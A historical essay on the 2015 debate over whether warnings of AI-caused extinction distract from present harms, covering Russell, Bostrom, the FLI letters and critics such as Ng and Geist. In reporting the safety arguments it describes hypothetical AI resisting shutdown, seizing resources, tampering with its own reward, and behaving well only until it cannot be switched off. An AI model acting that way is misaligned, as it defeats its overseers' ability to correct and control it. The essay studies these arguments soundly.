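# The 2015 debate over whether warnings about AI and human extinction distract from present harms, and its course since

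## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and how the press reported them

In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Microsoft founder Bill Gates and some AI researchers warned that artificial intelligence might one day threaten humanity. Journalists, computer scientists and policy analysts replied that such warnings took attention, money or political effort away from more pressing problems. People have since made this argument, the distraction claim, in several versions, and they are still debating it in late 2026.

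An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, though in this debate the term nearly always refers to extinction. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking. Present harms are those that AI systems in use already cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, job loss, surveillance and unsafe products. Many writers call these near-term harms.

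### Bostrom, Musk and Hawking

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought the idea of superintelligence to general readers in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether people could build a first, "seed" AI in a way that would let them survive a possible intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design until its abilities are beyond human reach. In his account, the one advantage people have is that they act first.

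Hawking had already raised the subject in May 2014, in an article in The Independent written with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

Musk was blunter, tweeting in August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur mentioned the tweet when he went further that autumn. On 24 October, he took audience questions at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Live Science (2014), he began with "If I were to guess" and said of AI that humanity's biggest existential threat was "probably that". Most reports omitted the hedge but kept the comparison in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns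 artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk also called for an international framework to regulate AI.

Hawking made his best-known statement on 2 December, again in answer to a question about something else. The BBC had asked him about the new software he used to speak, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while biological evolution held humans back. The report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time".

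### A capable system with a badly specified goal

In his answer, Hawking gave a reason to think that machines might outpace people, but no reason why they would then hurt people. Russell had published the missing part of the argument, which concerns goals, a few weeks earlier.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) described what can happen when a system looks for the action that scores best on an objective that omits some of what people care about. If the system controls *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values, because any gain on the scored variables, however slight, is worth any loss on the rest. If one of the unscored variables is something people value, they lose it. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

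*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container and whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Its designer should have made a clean floor the goal. Proof alone cannot rule out such errors, because a proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may poorly describe what people wanted, as with the vacuum cleaner. Engineers cannot prove that ψ is desirable, because no one has formally defined "desirable".

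A vacuum cleaner with a bad goal is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off. Russell and colleagues described two effects that could prevent the owner of a far more capable machine from doing the same. Even without malice or consciousness, a system that picks the actions most likely to complete its task could keep people from shutting it down or reassigning it, since either would leave the task undone. It could also gather resources, such as information and freedom of action, that help with almost any task.

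Specification errors were already common in software, so few would have disputed the vacuum cleaner example. People disagreed about whether machines would ever be capable enough for such an error to threaten everyone. Russell and colleagues themselves noted that a panel convened in 2008 and 2009 by the AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel's members still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable.

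### The January letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute was then a year-old volunteer group working to reduce existential risks, with Tegmark as its president. At the start of January 2015 it gathered about 70 researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. It admitted no press, and participants could not quote one another without permission. The programme, reproduced in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four long sessions. Three covered jobs and the economy, when human-level AI might arrive, and the law of autonomous systems. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the other, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

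The institute released its open letter on 11 January. A notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), reported over 70 initial signatories, and the total later passed 8,000. The letter is a few mild paragraphs long. Its signatories wrote of AI's promise, including an end to disease and poverty, and recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial". They also wanted to avoid "potential pitfalls", which they did not name. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its sharpest sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

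The details were in an attached research agenda, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The agenda began with short-term questions: unemployment and inequality, who pays when a self-driving car crashes, autonomous weapons, privacy, and security against hackers. Long-term control of very capable systems came second, with superintelligence near the end of that part.

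The text was mild enough that people who disagreed about the danger could sign it. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio; the founders of the AI company DeepMind; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute devoted to the risk from superintelligence. Hawking and Musk also signed, and most newspapers led their reports with those two.

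BBC News headlined its story *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the letter's signatories had asked for more AI research. The story itself was better. It mentioned job losses and broken infrastructure and, under the subheading "Rampant AI", Hawking's December remark about the end of the human race. Statt's (2015) *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, on the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", but added that it was decades away. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending* (2015) described the letter as a "deal" to save humanity and ran a picture of the Terminator. IFLScience wrote in a caption that leading thinkers wanted "to prevent the creation of terminators". Some coverage was sober, including *Scientists urge artificial intelligence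 safety focus* (2015), which the science news site Phys.org carried.

Within the week, Erik Sofge, who wrote about robots for Popular Science, criticized the coverage in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and the BBC's headline false, and pointed out that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anyone who helped to write the letter. Sofge had telephoned two people who were involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter and the agenda, told him that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria and raise nearer-term concerns. Sofge's example of such a concern was a mortgage lender's software that breaks privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Selman said superintelligence was "one angle that you could worry about" but "not that big of a worry for us".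 Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing except superintelligence.

Sofge was right about the headlines, as the letter itself shows, but his description of the people behind it was less accurate. He acknowledged that some researchers were extremely concerned about superintelligence, but called them an extreme minority and said the institute had included their question for completeness, not out of urgency. But the institute existed to reduce existential risks, and Daniel Dewey, one of the agenda's three named authors, held an Oxford fellowship in machine superintelligence, so Selman spoke for only part of the coalition. When Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars on 15 January, Sofge added a note to his article conceding that he had perhaps "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence".

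### Musk's gift, Gates's answer and the grants

Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement that Robohub reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). AI safety is the research field concerned mainly with keeping very capable AI from causing catastrophe. But socalTECH, a Los Angeles technology newsletter, headlined its report *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015).

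Gates joined in on 28 January, when a user in a Reddit question-and-answer session asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied, according to Quartz. He expected machines to do many jobs first, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and to become a worry a few decades later. The Week shortened this to "Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans". It also reported that Eric Horvitz, a research director at Gates's company, had said days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Horvitz had signed the January letter, so signing it did not necessarily mean sharing Musk's fears.

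By the middle of the year, writers were attributing the same warning to all three famous men. In *Brace yourself, humanity!*, Symons (2015) described them all as warning against machines whose interests conflict with ours. Hawking, at least, had by then moved closer to Russell's argument, telling a London conference that people must make sure computers "have goals aligned with ours".

On 1 July the institute announced its first grants, which gave about 7 million dollars to 37 research teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Roughly 6 million came from Musk. Open Philanthropy added the other 1.186 million because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). Dario Amodei, later the head of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the advisers who read the applications for Open Philanthropy.

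The money also funded work on subjects other than superintelligence. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists a project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values alongside others on AI's economic effects, systems that explain their decisions, and human control of weapons. The weapons study received $136,000, according to *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a report on the website of the Oxford Martin School, home of Bostrom's institute. Fortune (2015) was more careful than that headline, writing that the disasters in question "aren't the typical Hollywood fare".

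A new Terminator film opened that week, and Tegmark said in the institute's announcement that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Critics would soon accuse the institute, which he headed, of causing a distraction too.

### The July letter on autonomous weapons

On 28 July, Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented a second open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute had also helped to organise this one. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it.

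The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerned weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Its signatories judged autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They warned of terrorists, dictators and warlords using these weapons, and did not mention superintelligence.

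Press reports conflated the two letters. WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), a public radio story, described the July letter as setting out concerns already "aired in a similar letter in January". An article in The Conversation on the proposed ban noted that Musk, Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had all warned of AI's dangers to mankind, and added that Wozniak expected humans to end up as the robots' pets. The confusion was partly excusable, because Musk and Hawking had signed both letters, the same institute was behind both, and the January research agenda included autonomous weapons among its short-term questions. But the January letter itself never mentioned these weapons. Readers of these reports could easily have mistaken a proposed treaty on weapons expected within a few years for another warning about machines taking over.

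### What the distraction claim asserts

Tegmark and Selman thought that killer robots from films were distracting people from research on AI. The critics of 2015 thought the warnings themselves were the distraction, but they disagreed about what the warnings distracted people from.

Some AI scientists and commentators said the warnings hurt people whom AI was already harming or soon would. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that gave its mocking Luddite Award to the "alarmists", feared that the warnings would hold back AI's benefits. A Vox reporter who went to a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers, thought the warnings hurt the world's poor. Critics who fear for AI's benefits generally want fewer rules for the industry, while those who object to surveillance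 or discrimination usually want more. Moving donations from AI research to malaria nets satisfies neither group.

How the warnings are said to distract matters as much as what they are said to distract from, because each kind of distraction calls for different evidence. If they divert public attention, people who hear about extinction should become less concerned about present harms, which a survey experiment can test. If they divert money, the critic has to show where the funds would otherwise have gone, which is hard to do for Musk's $10 million. If they affect lawmaking, the question is whether legislators who take up one danger neglect the other or end up dealing with both.

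Warnings about superintelligence could distract from present harms even if the danger is real, since a real danger can still get more than its share of attention. Most critics in 2015 also argued that superintelligence was too remote to need work yet. Russell and others who wanted to start early had an answer ready for this second argument.

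## Why some researchers wanted work on the risk to begin in 2015

Russell and the others who wanted to start early answered that the date of superintelligence was only half the question. The other half was how long it would take to make such a system safe. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, put the argument most compactly. In May 2015 a reader asked him for the short version, and he gave it on Slate Star Codex in five steps:

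1. If humanity does not destroy itself, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. Progress will continue from there, and AI will end up far above the human level.
3. Such AI will in time be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals match ours.
4. Researchers can already do useful work on getting those goals right.
5. They should start now, because it would be unwise to wait until the need is obvious.

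Alexander was more than 95% confident in each of the first three steps, which assume only that present trends continue, and about 50% confident in the last two. Hardly any of his readers seriously disputed the first three, but many doubted the last two because they saw no point in worrying yet.

### What the argument rested on

Russell thought human-level AI might be only a few breakthroughs away. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he named one of them, planning at several levels of abstraction. A person going to a conference books a flight and takes a taxi without thinking through the billion or so physical actions involved. DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned by itself to play Atari games, could not plan like this and failed at games that required thinking many steps ahead. If researchers solved two or three such problems, Russell said, it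 was not clear to him that any major obstacle would remain. Money was also speeding up the field's progress. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes published by a charity evaluator, he thought the case for delay had weakened over the previous five to ten years.

An obvious remedy for badly written goals, like the robot vacuum cleaner's, is to let the machine learn what people want. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he was working on one way to do this, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people and infers what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner get up, grind beans and look happy should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. A robot that has missed some part of human values might cook the cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. Manufacturers would have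 strong commercial reasons to prevent such mistakes, but Russell did not know whether values good enough for a household robot would suffice in a far more capable machine.

Luke Muehlhauser thought the research would take several decades. He directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, and in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) he called the problem harder than managing climate change. His view rested on judgement rather than calculation. Alexander supported it with the example of the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where leading researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers to understand human language. The example shows that experts can badly underestimate a problem, but it doesn't show that this one would take decades.

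Hardly anyone was working on the risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's institute at about 1 million dollars each. Alexander remarked that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. Russell told GiveWell that his colleagues stayed away because the subject reminded them of science fiction, and because some took any talk of danger as an attack on their field. They also had nearer-term projects, and Russell knew that work on the risk would take time and attention from these. He still thought it worth doing, because society would reject advanced AI altogether if it did not seem safe.

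Alexander suggested a small effort, starting with a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, who would then need a few years to produce their first technical results. He doubted that money was still the main shortage after Musk's gift, or that more publicity would help. He wanted capable people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI to think about the problem. Muehlhauser, though, openly asked for people to be moved from another cause. At MIRI he wrote that "much less top-flight cognitive talent" should go into climate change mitigation and much more into AI safety. He did not name the present harms of AI as a cause that should lose people.

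### Neither a near date nor a tiny probability

If the safety research takes 30 years and human-level AI arrives in 2050, the median answer in a survey Muehlhauser cited, researchers have to begin by 2020. Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected a later date than the surveyed scientists did, but they were too unsure to rule out an early one. The argument fails only if the research turns out to be quick, or if human-level AI will almost certainly take much longer to arrive than the research takes to complete.

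Russell and colleagues wrote in the research agenda that the probability of success in building AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify the research. This was separate from the probability that such AI would then kill everyone. They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if they do not expect one. They thought few people could confidently call the chance of building such AI negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Two or three famous mistakes do not prove that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong, but they are a good reason not to stake much on such experts being right.

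One of Alexander's readers thought this was Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. But the probabilities people were quoting were not tiny. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article from December 2014, Muehlhauser reported that leading AI scientists gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe from human-level AI and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. He added that people who build AI are not experts in long-term forecasting.

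In July 2015 Russell responded to those who said that human-level AI might never come. In an interview quoted in Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* (2015), he compared their position to "driving straight toward a cliff" and hoping to run out of gas. The comparison holds only if the danger is real, and GiveWell listed several reasons for doubt. Narrower systems might transform the world first. Capable AI might arrive as a set of tools, without any system that chooses its own actions. Progress might be slow enough to manage, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of strong human players to beating all of them. GiveWell still concluded that, with stakes this large, such uncertainty was a reason to prepare.

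Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, pointed to the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, described how its scientists had investigated whether a nuclear explosion could burn up the atmosphere. This is a good precedent for investigating an unlikely danger, but a weaker one for doing so decades ahead, because the scientists wrote their report six months before the first test.

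### Corrections of misreadings

Many critics were answering a different argument. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had called fear of AI a distraction from dangers such as cheap killer drones, and the website Edge published replies from other scientists and writers. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worriers were relying on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why superintelligent robots would want to depose their masters. Muehlhauser replied for MIRI that neither he nor Bostrom assumed exponential progress or malice. Like Russell, he expected the harm to come from an AI pursuing an ordinary goal, such as calculating digits of pi. He acknowledged that some participants might be responding to arguments they had heard elsewhere.

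A month later he made the same two corrections for a wider audience in the World Economic Forum article, but was more tentative about the danger. He wrote that AI risk might turn out like the damage to the ozone layer, which governments dealt with once they understood it. Or it might be where climate science was in 1975, when a few scientists were assembling an early case and there was no consensus.

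The misreadings continued. Miles Brundage, a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures* the following summer. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) complained of numerous opinion pieces that claimed to debunk Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited present AI was. Bostrom had argued that the safety problem was hard enough to justify serious research even if highly intelligent machines were decades away, and he had never denied the limits of present AI.

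Brundage reported several doubts about a sudden intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely spread for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Bengio suspected that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite having larger brains than humans. Brundage considered these questions open and important enough to deserve research.

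Muehlhauser and Brundage described Bostrom's argument correctly. But the journalists' mistake was partly understandable, because Musk himself had compared developing AI to summoning a demon.

### Alexander's list of worried researchers

Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and several writers sought the views of people who were. One of these writers, the technologist Ramez Naam, consulted Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and three others in the field (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Littman dismissed predictions of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" as unrealistic.

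Alexander thought that articles like Naam's kept quoting the same few sceptics, so he responded with a list in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He included only prominent people in AI, which meant full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists at large companies. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines begin to outthink people and improve themselves. Ten living researchers qualified, including Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander added two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

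He had chosen these ten people because they held the view, so his list cannot show how common it was. Not all ten were worried, because his criteria also let in people who expected a singularity but did not fear it. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. David McAllester, a Chicago computer scientist, called the singularity dangerous, but he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to leave time for experiments, which is close to the case for waiting. Still, the list has enough counterexamples to refute a claim Popular Science had made that January, that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence.

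One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, there would be nobody left to trust. A later survey of machine-learning researchers gave better evidence of how common the concern was. Respondents gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, according to Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), but were divided over whether that made it an important problem to work on.

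Alexander also argued on Slate Star Codex that the sceptics and the worried hardly disagreed. LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it". He wanted ethics panels like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz thought even a small chance of disaster was worth some time and effort. Alexander thought both camps wanted "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. Krakovna (2015) took up the point for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, concluding that researchers agreed "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

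This was a slight oversimplification. LeCun had added that there was "quite a bit of time", and Alexander admitted that there were serious differences over how soon to act. But if LeCun and Horvitz accepted that a few people should work on the risk, they were not arguing with Russell over research funds. They objected more to the publicity.

### Whether anyone could do useful work so early

The harder objection was that nobody yet knew enough to help, so work on AI safety in 2015 might later look silly. When Alexander and his readers discussed his five steps, they compared such work to Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them.

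Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that the first task was to find out what kind of problem it was, and that no one was proposing to write a conscience for a machine of 2075. He said people had already made some progress. One example is wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward itself. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to activate them, and lose interest in everything else. An AI built to cure cancer could likewise overwrite its count of cancers cured.

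Russell had described the same problem to Quanta Magazine as one an engineer could work on. He said it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal of raising the score, since it could act only inside the game. The proof would be much harder if DQN had a robot arm and could reach the console. Such problems were not obvious, even to experts. Russell's own textbook included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in 1994, but according to Koch in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he later said the book had missed the King Midas problem.

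Alexander argued against waiting to test human-level systems because of what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". While people can still switch an AI off, its best way to cure cancer is to do medical research that they approve of. Once they can't switch it off, it may have more drastic options, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little. A second argument is that if AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or months, there would be no time for tests. This depends on the kind of sudden jump that Hanson thought implausible. The treacherous turn doesn't require such a jump, and it is the better answer to McAllester's hope of learning from safe early systems.

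Russell conceded part of the objection, telling GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework and that government funders were unlikely to pay for the research until there was one. Systems that rewrite themselves were especially difficult. Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, so engineers cannot prove in advance that a system able to turn itself into any program will always behave well. Russell did not know how much real systems would change themselves. In 2015, then, researchers could state some of the problems precisely but could hardly state others, and Alexander's 50% seems about right.

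Russell also wrote about nearer dangers. In September 2015 the World Economic Forum asked him what would happen if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control. In *What if*, he wrote almost entirely about autonomous weapons. He described insect-sized robots that could kill a person with a one-gram explosive charge, and he argued for a treaty like those banning biological weapons and blinding lasers. Worrying about superintelligence had evidently not distracted him from these dangers, but the critics were more concerned about the people who read the headlines.

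## Critics who said AI's present problems deserved the attention

Andrew Ng knew far more about building AI than Musk, Hawking or Gates. He had taught it at Stanford and worked on it at Google, and by early 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*, McMillan (2015) reported for WIRED that talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence irritated Ng, who called it "a distraction". He thought people should worry more about automation, such as robot truck drivers, than about machines like the Terminator.

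Ng said more that month in *The case against killer robots*, an interview with the news site Fusion (later Splinter). He said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he worked on to software that could turn evil. He compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could usefully work on yet. He said the bigger worry was that machines would displace workers in all kinds of fields, and faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

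Ng made three separate arguments: that the danger is unreal, that it is too far off to work on, and that attention to it draws attention away from present problems. Only the third is the distraction claim. Research on an unreal or very remote danger would be wasted, but a few people doing it would take nothing from truck drivers. Most of the critics of 2015 and 2016 did not separate these arguments, and they said much more about the technology than about distraction.

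Ng's evidence about the technology came from machine translation. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Russell also thought new ideas were necessary, but perhaps only two or three. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, which in 2026 looks far too long. He was also responding to a fear that machines would become conscious and turn evil, but Russell's argument about badly specified goals doesn't require machines to do either.

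Ng offered no evidence that concern about superintelligence was distracting people from job loss. He named nobody who had stopped thinking about jobs because of it, and the people he was criticising had begun their January research agenda with unemployment and inequality. Mass job loss was still a prediction in 2015. According to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Ng told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income, or paying people to study.

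At the same conference Ng said he did not object to committees that studied killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it", so he presumably did not think they hurt workers. A year later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his harsher view that the hype about evil AI served to whitewash job displacement. This is closer to an accusation of a cover-up than of a distraction, and it resembles the later charge that AI companies gain from talk of extinction.

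### Impossible, or only distant

The most detailed case against superintelligence came from Edward Moore Geist, a historian who held a nuclear security fellowship at Stanford. Geist (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* and called the book "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist".

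Geist argued from the history of AI. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that repeatedly searched for a step that would bring it closer to its goal. It could solve any completely specified symbolic problem, but most real problems are hard because nobody can specify them completely. In the 1970s researchers decided that a program's power came from its knowledge and hardly at all from its reasoning methods. If so, a machine could not become superintelligent just by improving its reasoning.

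Adding knowledge had limits too. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown mathematically that even with simple-looking languages for storing knowledge, a program might in the worst case need exponential time to answer a query. If the time doubles with each added fact, ten more facts make the program about a thousand times slower. Geist concluded that extra computing power and data would always bring diminishing returns. He did not think this would prevent human-level AI, but thought it would probably prevent an unstoppable AI from appearing suddenly.

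The same worst case applies to people, which weakens the argument. Geist quoted a textbook's remark that "intelligence is possible because Nature is kind", meaning that many problems are easier than the worst case. Knowing that a limit applies to every possible reasoner is not enough to work out how far above human ability it lies.

His other example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own concepts and rules. It won a national tournament of a space-fleet wargame in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had to weed out its many stupid ideas, and he eventually restricted its ability to modify itself because some of the changes damaged it. Geist inferred that a machine that invents new concepts as it grows smarter will also change the meaning of its goals, so Bostrom's plan to give it lasting, friendly goals would fail. This is a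 serious objection to Bostrom's remedy, but it makes the danger look worse, because Geist expected the goals to drift towards something like survival and reproduction. He thought this could happen in systems less intelligent than people.

Other sceptics objected more to the timing of the warnings. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. AI systems at the time could "barely guide robots to open doors". Some critics were plainly annoyed. Lanier said that the discussion was "really about religion", and Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, found it "ridiculous to talk about such things so early".

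Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had publicly dismissed the fear as a "Frankenstein complex". He was milder in conversation with Khatchadourian, accepting that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. He had written a brief paper on them decades earlier, and had decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said that nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would accept that it could come within a million years. He added that he could be wrong about the rate of progress and, as a scientist, wanted to be shown the evidence.

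Khatchadourian reported one such judgement that soon came into question. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and that it would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw, but added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. Etzioni wanted the people who were worried to supply proof, but Russell put that burden on the sceptics, telling Khatchadourian that, as far as he knew, no one had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

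These arguments are about whether work on superintelligence was worth doing in 2015, and they could all be correct even if no one had neglected a present harm. Khatchadourian reported that researchers complained of a distraction, but he gave no example of a near-term problem that lost money or attention because of Bostrom.

### Submarines and stupid machines

Geist did make the distraction claim, and he was more specific than Ng about what the warnings distracted from. He wrote that the exaggerated risks of self-improving machines should not distract people from "the existential risks we already face", above all nuclear weapons, which AI was about to make more dangerous. His example was a programme of submarine-hunting drones at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack. If cheap drones can find those submarines,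 nuclear powers can no longer count on being able to retaliate. The drones needed hardly any technology beyond what self-driving cars already had.

Geist also wrote that the money for Bostrom's kind of AI safety research would be better spent on those existing risks. Moving money between these fields is easier to imagine than moving it from AI safety to truck drivers, because the Future of Life Institute existed to reduce existential risks in general. But Musk had given his $10 million specifically for AI, and Geist offered no figures for either field and did not say who would move the money. His article was also unluckily timed, appearing on 30 July 2015, two days after Russell and Walsh had presented their letter against autonomous weapons.

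That December, Joel Achenbach of the Washington Post identified a different present danger, which he called "superstupidity". In The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from his article, he described complex systems that no single person fully understands and that can fail in ways nobody predicts. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs helped send the Dow Jones index down almost 1,000 points within minutes, before it recovered. Boris Katz, an AI researcher at MIT, told him that people give machines too much power and badly thought-out rules. A machine will then sometimes do the wrong thing, Katz said, "but not because it wants to kill you".

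Russell could have said the same. He and Katz were describing the same fault, a badly written instruction, in machines of very different power. Some research on that fault might therefore help with both dangers, which makes it harder to set present problems against future ones.

Achenbach doubted that superintelligence was near, and so did his sources. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said of the singularity that "it rarely comes up", and pointed out that self-driving cars still struggled with rain and snow. Achenbach suggested superstupidity to "anyone looking for something to worry about in the near future", but he did not argue that the fear of superintelligence did any harm. He gave evidence of how superintelligence had become news, which he called as much a story about media relations as about technology. Tegmark had put together the 2014 article on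 AI and recruited Hawking and the others as co-authors, and CNBC then ran the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking". This explains how the subject got attention, but not what the newspapers would have printed otherwise.

### Discrimination that researchers had measured by 2016

In January 2015, Sofge used a hypothetical mortgage lender as an example of a present concern to contrast with superintelligence, though researchers had already measured real cases.

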